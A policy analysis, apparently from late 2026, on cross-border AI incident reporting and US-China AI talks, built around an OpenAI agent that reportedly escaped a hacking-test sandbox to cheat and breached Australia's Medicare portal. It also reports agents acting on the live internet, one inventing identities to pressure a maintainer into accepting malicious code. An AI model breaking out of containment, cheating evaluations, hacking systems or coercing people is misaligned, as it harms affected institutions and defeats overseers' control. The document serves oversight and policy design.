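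The first chance to find the earlier Medicare breach, which nobody yet knew about, came in July, when Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion involving tens of thousands of automated actions. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the US think tank IAPS, reports that OpenAI did not find evidence that its own models were responsible until 18 or 19 July. Clearwater (2026), a security company, reports that two OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking abilities and were looking for a way to cheat on the test. IAPS calls this the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a whole attack against its developer's intentions.

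Both companies published accounts, and the publicity worked as an informal alert. Anthropic searched its own records and reported a similar incident on 30 July. OpenAI reviewed billions of its agents' test and training runs. Governments could have issued an alert at that point and asked public bodies in many countries to check their logs for the same kind of activity. Services Australia might have found the June intrusion that way, although the portal was old and may not have kept detailed enough records.

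By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach, but the Australian government did not know about it. Australia requires operators of certain critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, according to CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*, but an operator can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. OpenAI had no matching duty to report. OpenAI and Anthropic later conceded to the Australian parliament that they decide for themselves whether to report such cases, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech television report based on Reuters.

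OpenAI took another four weeks to notify anyone in Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the formal notice. Whether Altman knew about the breach by then is not public. An alert system with a deadline would have made the most difference, since Canberra would have known in mid-August if OpenAI had been required to send a first notice within three days.

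OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox for public reports of security flaws. Staff found it the next afternoon during a daily check. They began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The same day, Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and electronic intelligence agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of it until nine days after the email.

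A staffed contact point would have saved most of those nine days. Services Australia was partly at fault. National auditors had already judged its arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). But OpenAI's delay after its own discovery was about three times as long, and the company could easily have telephoned.

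Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September, Australian time. He had told Altman that the company took "way too long" and that an email to a public mailbox was unacceptable. As far as is publicly known, other governments learned about the breach when the public did. OpenAI had disclosed six other cases of misbehaving agents a week earlier, so these governments had good reason to ask whether the same review had found incidents involving their own websites. An alert system would have let them ask before the press conference, and might have given them technical details that the public didn't need.

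OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company called the breach a new kind of cyber incident and offered to help Australia develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such events. On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney about new measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

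The government had meanwhile ordered a rapid review. Under the *Terms of Reference* published by the prime minister's department (PM&C), officials were to examine reporting obligations, thresholds and pathways, partly to inform Australia's work on international "common standards for safety incident reporting". On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. It withheld the review itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Other governments can therefore read what Australia intends to change but not the analysis behind it, unless Canberra shares that privately.

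### What an alert system would need

Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. The United States has published the most detailed definition, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for developers from NIST, NSA and CISA. NIST is the US standards agency and includes the American AI evaluation institute. The agencies write "super intelligence" where others write AI because an executive order requires it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

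The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits on its task, or the measures that keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take those actions. The Medicare breach probably qualifies, although the agent got around blocks set by Services Australia and the definition concerns limits set by the operator, OpenAI. The breach fits the definition assuming OpenAI implicitly forbade its agent to break into websites.

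The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* stresses that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its data is the target of a cyber incident. An agent that makes unauthorised payments may cause a control incident without any hacking. If a criminal hides an instruction in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies consider the action instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident. Most of the AI-assisted attacks that Canada and others reported in the autumn would also fall outside the definition, because people directed them.

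An alert system limited to control incidents would miss those attacks, and a cyber channel would miss the unauthorised payments. Because investigators often can't tell in the first hours whether an attacker was involved, a sensible system would accept reports of both kinds of incident and let governments sort them later.

Severity classes would help the recipient decide how fast to react. NIST, NSA and CISA advise each developer to set its own severity scores and list the subject among areas for future work, so two companies could grade the same event differently. A useful scale would grade an AI's behaviour separately from the harm it caused. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so a scale based on harm alone would rank it below the theft of a laptop full of patient records. But the breach also showed that an agent denied information might hack a government server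 to get it, which matters to every country with government websites.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already scores incidents that users of commercial AI systems describe publicly. Cases in its most serious category rose from 1.9 to 14.1 per 30 days, according to ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see*. These counts depend on what people choose to post, so they are a rough guide to the trend and provide little information about incidents inside laboratories.

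The triggers for an alert should include near misses. The US agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agent's failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare seems to be at least that. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that in September Marles called the agent's contacts with the institute and two state bodies "entirely normal", but the tabled documents cast doubt on that description for at least one of them. An alert about the attempt could not have saved the portal, because the agent moved on within about an hour, but it could have helped other agencies recognize similar attempts.

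Each government would also need a contact point that is always staffed and knows whom to call next. The Medicare case suggests that this contact point should serve both the cyber agency and the AI institute, since Australia's institute was among the last to hear even though it has the clearest reason to study a misbehaving agent. Britain's cyber centre and AI Security Institute are now working together on how to respond to incidents involving agents.

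Deadlines are harder to set because it takes time to establish the facts. One solution is to require a short first notice soon after discovery and a full report later. Burke, the Australian home affairs minister, said the time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If that is roughly right, a first notice after several days may arrive too late for other users of the same software.

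Governments can warn others quickly, at least when the operation is small. In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. Agents had taken unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. The institute contained the incident in roughly an hour, told those affected and published a report in early August. It had far fewer runs to check than OpenAI, which had to search billions.

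Governments need rules on confidentiality. Cyber agencies already use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that tell recipients how far they may pass on a document. Governments could use the same labels for AI incidents, marking a report of an unrepaired flaw red and general advice clear.

### Reporting duties and existing cyber channels

Governments can only warn one another about incidents they hear of, so a cross-border system depends on domestic reporting rules. These differ widely.

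| | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the Commission's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| United Kingdom | Undecided | Serious AI incidents and possibly near misses | Undecided | Under study |
| Australia | AI developers, to the government | Misaligned behaviour and hacking by agents; near misses under discussion | "Time-bound", length undecided | Legislation planned for 2027 |
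| United States, federal | Developers, to NIST and the NSA | Control incidents and near misses | None | Voluntary |
| California | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency services office | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the broadest reporting duty in force. Companies that follow its voluntary code of practice promise a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and within five days of discovering a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI signed the code, so it might have had to report the incident in August if the portal had belonged to a European ministry, though it could have argued that reading general health statistics was not serious enough.

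Britain is less advanced. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said they would consider reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses under the regime that a cyber security bill now before parliament would create. The regime would cover essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and ministers want it to cover loss of control as well.

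Australia's plans are less firm than headlines have suggested. The third recommendation is to "consider" mandatory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published text creates no new duty and sets no start date. Albanese went further in person, promising a regulator that could impose significant penalties, including on companies that fail to notify the government rapidly. He also said that national AI standards due by the end of the year would set out how companies must report.

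In the United States, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask developers to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). Developers must still meet any existing duty to report cyber incidents to CISA. The agencies also want companies to coordinate with affected parties, which could include a foreign agency such as Services Australia. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion article by a security executive, argues that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The criticism has some force, because the agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train and test agents.

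Reporting rules for cyber incidents are stricter. Graduate School USA's *Federal Incident Response for Agency Practitioners Course* teaches US government staff to notify CISA within one hour. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 comes closest to a working cross-border alert system. Operators of important services must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. If the incident affects other member states, the national authorities must notify those states and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

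Governments could extend such channels to AI incidents faster than they could build new ones. However, these channels rely on the organisation under attack to start the process, and in the Medicare case the organisation that knew about the incident was a developer on another continent. Extended channels would also have to accept reports from developers and pass them to the victim's government, even when the developer's own government is slow to act. NIST plans to split its core guidance on incident response into a part on cyber incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Other governments could use the same division.

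### Objections

An alert system could send more warnings than anyone can read. The Straits Times reported in *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* that the Australian Signals Directorate issued more than 4,400 warnings about possible malicious activity in a year, 80% more than the year before. OpenAI and Anthropic may be investigating tens of thousands of security breaches involving their agents, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. Reporting also takes up the sender's time. A government review in Australia conceded that compliance reporting draws scarce cyber staff away from responding to incidents, according to geomastery's *a harder target*.

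The usual proposal is to send only serious cases at once and collect the rest in a regular digest. This would help, but governments would need to define the categories carefully. If officials had classed the Medicare breach as minor, the Australian government might have learned of it from a monthly digest no sooner than it did from OpenAI's email. Unauthorised entry into another country's government systems should probably trigger an immediate alert, whatever the damage. A common form would also reduce the work for companies, which could otherwise have to complete a different questionnaire for each government.

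Developers may worry about commercial secrets, especially when the incident involves an unreleased model. OpenAI's email shows that a useful warning need not reveal them. In a few sentences, it described how the model got in, what it read and what it left behind, which is most of what Services Australia needed to start work. It revealed nothing about how OpenAI had built or trained the model. Investigators may later need to know why the agent behaved as it did. That information is more sensitive, but an evaluation institute could handle it under a separate confidential agreement.

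Governments have their own reasons to keep incidents quiet. An alert about a hacked server reveals a weakness in a state's defences, and the recipients may include governments that spy on it. Australian officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Victims could fix the flaw before sharing the method, or tell only a few allies at first. But other countries that run the same software remain exposed while they wait. The Five Eyes partners have secure channels, so they can share such warnings more easily than a large group could.

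Companies also fear punishment. The Australian review recommended exploring protection for companies that report promptly. The model is the country's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how officials may use information that companies volunteer after a cyberattack. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists this alongside a proposed offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because fines are too small to matter to them.

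Both measures could work together if the protection covered the report and the offence covered the earlier negligence. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome mandatory reporting, but that was before the government proposed the offence. A company that fears prosecution has reason to have its lawyers check every sentence before it reports, and OpenAI took four weeks to report even when no such offence existed.

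## Can consultation include China and the wider world?

China already takes part in some consultation, mostly through direct talks with Washington. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and their officials held a first formal dialogue on AI. The two governments also agreed to open an emergency channel for AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November. The United Nations gives every country a seat, but its new AI bodies can only study and discuss. Washington and Beijing have been recruiting partners into rival technology groups.

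### The US–China talks

American and Chinese officials first met formally on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after their governments agreed to talk. The results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team and treated the talks as specialised work on AI risk. China saw them more as one pillar of the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. The dialogue then lapsed for about two years, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

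US-China dialogue on AI revived when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 14 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans for a protocol of best practices to keep terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that he thought China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. Five days later, a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI but did not mention terrorists or a protocol, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

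A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can keep it from terrorists fairly well. It can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, and governments could tell it whom to refuse. None of this works for an open-weight model. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so a strict protocol would require more of China than of the United States. That may explain why the Chinese statement was so general.

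#### September: a dialogue and a promised channel

On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries notify each other of serious AI incidents. The negotiators did not discuss chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later said the meeting was part of the eighth round of trade consultations and included the first AI dialogue under that mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

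Linking the AI dialogue to trade helps because Bessent and his counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, already meet regularly and report directly to their presidents. But their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the officials who would have to handle an AI emergency would also be fighting over tariffs.

Xi's visit to Washington later that week ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. Instead, each government published its own account. According to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's foreign ministry described the same two outcomes. The matching statements are useful, but each government can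 later interpret its own as it likes.

The governments did not fully agree on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Trump also limited what he would share. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he estimated the American lead at a year or more and told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up". An incident warning could stay within that limit because it need only describe what happened. A serious exchange on testing would be harder, since test methods can reveal what a government knows about a model's weaknesses.

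The OpenAI agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal shows why a channel between the US and Chinese governments could matter. If an American company's agent did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered the intrusion. Investor Stephen Wu told AFP, the French news agency, that the real questions were what counts as an incident and "who sits at each end".

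Even through a well-staffed channel, governments can share only what they know, and American developers have no general federal duty to report intrusions by their agents. China may have a similar problem. In AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, says that Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal anything that might hurt their reputation. In October, cyber researchers reported that agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent replied that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting.

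#### November: what came out of Shenzhen

Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the emergency mechanism was still not operational and that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Public accounts of the meeting do not suggest that this changed.

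Xi said China and the United States should communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said they had agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He also told Fox News that both wanted moderate safety rules. Yet on the day they met, he told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump's positions are compatible if he accepts an understanding between two presidents but rejects one that gives power to an international body.

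The most specific result concerned war. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he also gave a narrower version in the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version, unlike the broader one, would let a drone choose its own targets after a commander approved an attack. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so outsiders cannot tell which version Xi accepted. Joe Biden and Xi had publicly affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described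 covers more decisions, but it rests on his account alone.

Russia joined the talks for a three-way meeting the same day. Officials had reportedly discussed AI in nuclear command and control earlier that month (Azerbaijan's Zerkalo.az, *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах*, citing the South China Morning Post). The final declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four points and does not mention AI. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, where they could discuss AI, but set no date for it.

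| Subject | What officials announced | Publicly known state in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments confirmed it in May | One session, in September; the leaders discussed AI in November |
| Incident channel | Both governments announced it in September | Not operating in mid-November; no announced start since |
| Protocol to keep models from terrorists | Bessent announced it in May | No published text |
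| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it in November | No announced result |
| Human role in military decisions | Bessent described an agreement in November | No written text |

The talks are vulnerable to the dispute over technology. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The tighter rules took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She added that Chinese officials saw infighting in Washington and did not know whom to talk to.

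Some analysts think the summits mainly helped Beijing. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), says China achieved its goal "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". The criticism is stronger for farm exports, where Trump wanted deliveries, than for AI, where it helps in an emergency if officials on both sides have already met. Neither country loses its lead by talking for a few hours. But if the channel still has no staff after several more meetings, Kuo's criticism will apply to AI too.

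### Two technology blocs

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel to secure the supply chains behind AI. The State Department said it wanted to reduce dependence on suppliers that could use their position to pressure others, and denied that it was trying to isolate any country. About two dozen countries have joined, according to Reuters.

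Ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together against the theft or smuggling of AI technologies that could endanger national security. If "technologies" includes model weights, this is closer to a promise against stealing them than anything in the major joint texts on frontier models. The signatories also want to protect the ports, energy and computer networks on which AI production depends. The United Kingdom and Japan are also on the Dutch government's list of Paris Declaration signatories, so countries can support both groups.

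Jiji Press reported that the signatories had China in mind. The Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded that AI should benefit everyone and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

Membership does not guarantee special treatment. One day after Singapore signed, the United States announced that it would require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. Washington has a plausible reason for the rule, since Chinese companies can rent computing power in these countries, but the rule treats Singapore, which had just promised to help stop smuggling, the same as countries that had not signed.

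Xi launched China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 and used it to promote Chinese open-weight models. These models appeal to governments with little money, and the June ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models strengthened the case for them. But Reuters reports that Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to some of its leading models.

The US State Department has meanwhile drafted a letter asking the 35 signatories of an American "AI Opportunity Statement" from June to choose. The signatories include Pax Silica members and other countries that want to work with Washington on AI. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote, and warned that Pax Silica membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters saw an undated draft and could not establish when,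 or in what form, Washington would send it. The department declined to comment. Kazakhstan, which has critical minerals that both powers want, is the only country known to have joined both groups.

Washington has some reason to worry about dual membership if it plans to share chips, designs or unreleased models, because a partner that works closely with Beijing could pass them on. That worry is much weaker for safety warnings, which the United States has offered to exchange with China directly. If officials applied the letter broadly, Kazakhstan might have to leave a Chinese forum while Bessent kept talking to He Lifeng. The draft doesn't mention the UN, and members of either bloc could still take part there.

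### What the United Nations offers

The UN has discussed AI for longer than most of the groups that now consult on it. In an interview with the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces these discussions to 2013, when a UN human rights investigator raised the problem of weapons that choose their own targets. Governments began discussing such weapons in Geneva the next year, but there is still no binding treaty, and the talks recently suffered another setback. Other UN bodies worked on privacy, bias and ethics. Dwan says the Security Council followed these discussions more than it led them.

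The UN Security Council matters because its decisions can bind every UN member, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution. The Council heard proposals from outside experts and company heads, who had no vote, when it met on AI and international security on 23 September 2026.

Xinhua reported that all four speakers it named wanted better reporting of AI incidents, but their proposals differed. Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman proposed secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to tell one another about new threats. Dario Amodei proposed a notification system limited to incidents that matter for global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which an OpenAI agent had attacked in July, suggested requiring companies to share full traces, the complete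 records of what an agent did.

Delangue's proposal would give defenders the most information. But a full trace may contain a working attack on software that others have not yet patched, so publishing it immediately could help criminals. Altman's closed channels avoid that danger but exclude anyone the participants don't invite. Delaying publication by some weeks would resolve much of the conflict between the two proposals.

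They also disagreed about the remedy. Altman and Amodei wanted common standards for testing models. Delangue worried most about powerful AI ending up with a few companies and countries, and wanted more open-source tools to spread it. He also criticised basing decisions on frightening stories about AI. Each man's proposals suited his own business, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models and Hugging Face hosts open ones.

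A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 set up the UN's two permanent arrangements on AI. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve as individuals and summarise the evidence every year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments and others, with the first scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both cover only civilian uses of AI, so the question Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen is outside their remit.

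The panel and the dialogue can include countries that smaller groups would not invite. A health ministry with no AI specialists can read the panel's findings and question them in public. However, the panel cannot compel a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so it depends on published research and on what companies and governments volunteer. It would struggle to warn of a new danger in time, but is better placed to settle questions that allow more time, such as whether evidence about loss of control is strong enough to justify new rules.

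Regional forums can also bring the two powers together. At the APEC meetings in Shenzhen, the Chinese official chairing the preparatory talks reported "an important consensus" on AI after discussions that covered its safe deployment, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. He gave few details.

### Why many developing countries rank the risks differently

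Dwan helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. Western governments and civil society groups tended to frame AI as a human rights issue, while many developing countries preferred to talk about access, skills and economic growth, especially after the pandemic set back their development. When negotiators raised AI safety, some delegations asked whether it was a way to keep the technology from them.

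Dwan compares this suspicion to disputes over the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons for the time being and promised to work towards disarmament, while the others gave up the right to acquire them in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Many of the others think the five did not keep their side of the bargain. When any AI rule is proposed, governments with that history will ask who already has the technology, who must do without it, and what they will get in return.

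Events in 2026, notably the June ban and the November rule on chip licences, have made the suspicion more reasonable. The November rule was aimed at China, but an Indonesian company now needs Washington's permission to build a data centre, and Indonesia's government had no say in the rule.

The ranking also reflects a country's circumstances. If a country has few specialists and an unreliable electricity supply, missing out on AI in medicine or farming may look like a certain loss, while a biological attack looks remote. Its officials can do something about training and computers but little about how a laboratory in California tests a model. Delangue's worry about unequal access is about security as well as economics, because a hospital without good AI tools is harder to defend against attackers who have them.

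Opinion among developing countries varies and is changing. Kenya belongs to the network of evaluation institutes, and Kenya and South Africa were represented among the endorsers of the September call for controls on frontier models. Dwan sees a growing consensus that the UN should discuss safety and risk. But rich countries would be unwise to assume that access no longer matters. Offering defensive tools, training or help with testing would probably win more support for safety rules than another warning about catastrophe.

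### Should allies agree first, or should China be there from the start?

Some governments and company leaders would begin with trusted allies. At Evian, Amodei and Hassabis favoured closer coordination among democracies and tighter export controls on China. Allies can share secrets and agree faster, and they can invite others once the rules work. The Australia Group on chemical and biological exports expanded this way, from 15 countries in 1985 to 42 now.

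But China is still outside the Australia Group after four decades. Late entrants usually have to accept an existing text, and the more that text looks like a defence against China, the less likely China is to sign. Allies also need to agree among themselves first. The United States, the most important of them, blocked a joint G7 text on testing in the autumn and did not sign the Paris Declaration.

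The opposing argument is that an agreement without China cannot contain the risks. If allied governments stopped their companies from releasing a dangerous model's weights, users could still download a comparable Chinese model. Chan told AFP that some Chinese models are already capable enough to "cause some real trouble". Trump's main objection to slowing development is that China would catch up, so he is unlikely to accept limits that China doesn't share. Poorer countries matter too, since criminals and careless DNA suppliers can operate from any of them.

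Including everyone can lead to weak commitments or slow negotiations, as it did with the New Delhi Declaration and the biological weapons talks. Distrust also makes promises hard to check, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to admit the other's inspectors to its AI laboratories soon.

Whether to include China depends on what the agreement is for. Allies gain from sharing patches, attack traces and classified test results even if China stays out, and inviting China would endanger some of that work. But China needs to help write rules on releasing model weights or slowing development, because one large country outside those rules can undo much of their effect. Allies can also include China early in incident warnings at little risk, because the warnings need to reveal little about the model.

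A Chinese expert quoted by AI Safety in China similarly calls a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow work where interests overlap, such as exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and communication about incidents. She worries that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Parallel exercises seem the easiest to start with, because the two governments could rehearse the same fictional emergency separately and compare only the points at which each would have called the other.

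A deal between the United States and China would still leave out most countries, which might reasonably refuse to enforce rules written by two rivals. The G20 could help, since its members include China, India, Brazil and Indonesia as well as the G7 countries. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at its summit in Miami in December. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, will need American and Chinese consent for any joint text.

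## Do governments keep their commitments, and would a permanent body help?

No inspector checks whether governments keep their promises on AI security, so the best evidence of follow-through is about companies. Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by late 2025, and most of the frameworks were vague. About thirty countries now want firmer arrangements, possibly including a permanent international body, while the United States prefers voluntary ones.

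### What the Seoul companies promised and delivered

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. The companies promised to assess their models' risks before release and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless they reduced it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company can't keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework explaining all this. Details of the thresholds were due before the Paris summit of February 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields.

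METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* index lists frameworks from twelve signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published none by late 2025: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

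Anyone can verify this count by looking for the documents, but a thin framework counts the same as a thorough one. The count also doesn't show which companies were late. Companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so the deadline probably prompted many of them. Developers that never signed can't be counted as failures, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of China's leading AI companies. A company that misses one pledge can still sign the next, as Mistral AI did with the Paris Declaration in November 2026.

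*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what the twelve documents commit companies to do. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, scored each company on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They recorded the passage that justified each score and combined the scores into a weighted percentage. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

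To hold a company to its Seoul promise, a government would need to know how much risk the company considers intolerable. Every company scored below 25% on defining this level, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. Most frameworks also use phrases like "may consider" for drastic steps such as pausing development. Several companies judge their risk relative to their competitors, so they could all loosen their standards together. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

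The percentages look harsher than they are, because aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop the practices behind the criteria. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, also helped write the proposal that supplied those criteria. The ranking and the specific gaps are therefore more informative than the totals. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that a company may act more or less carefully than its framework suggests.

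Little public evidence exists on that last point. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and argues for outside reviewers to check. Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission such reviews. A review would catch a company that broke its own rules, but a company with very loose rules could pass easily.

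The *International AI Safety Report* update cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They showed the most commitment to measures such as watermarking, which marks content as made by AI, and the least to protecting model weights. Outsiders can notice a missing watermark, but they can't see how well a company protects its model weights. If companies do best where others can see the results, governments should worry most about promises that only an inspector could verify.

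### What the G7 measures

The G7 has its own scheme for companies, the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started during its presidency in 2023. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. The common questions make it easier to compare the companies that take part. But nobody checks the answers against what companies do, and companies can choose not to answer. Governments don't report under the scheme.

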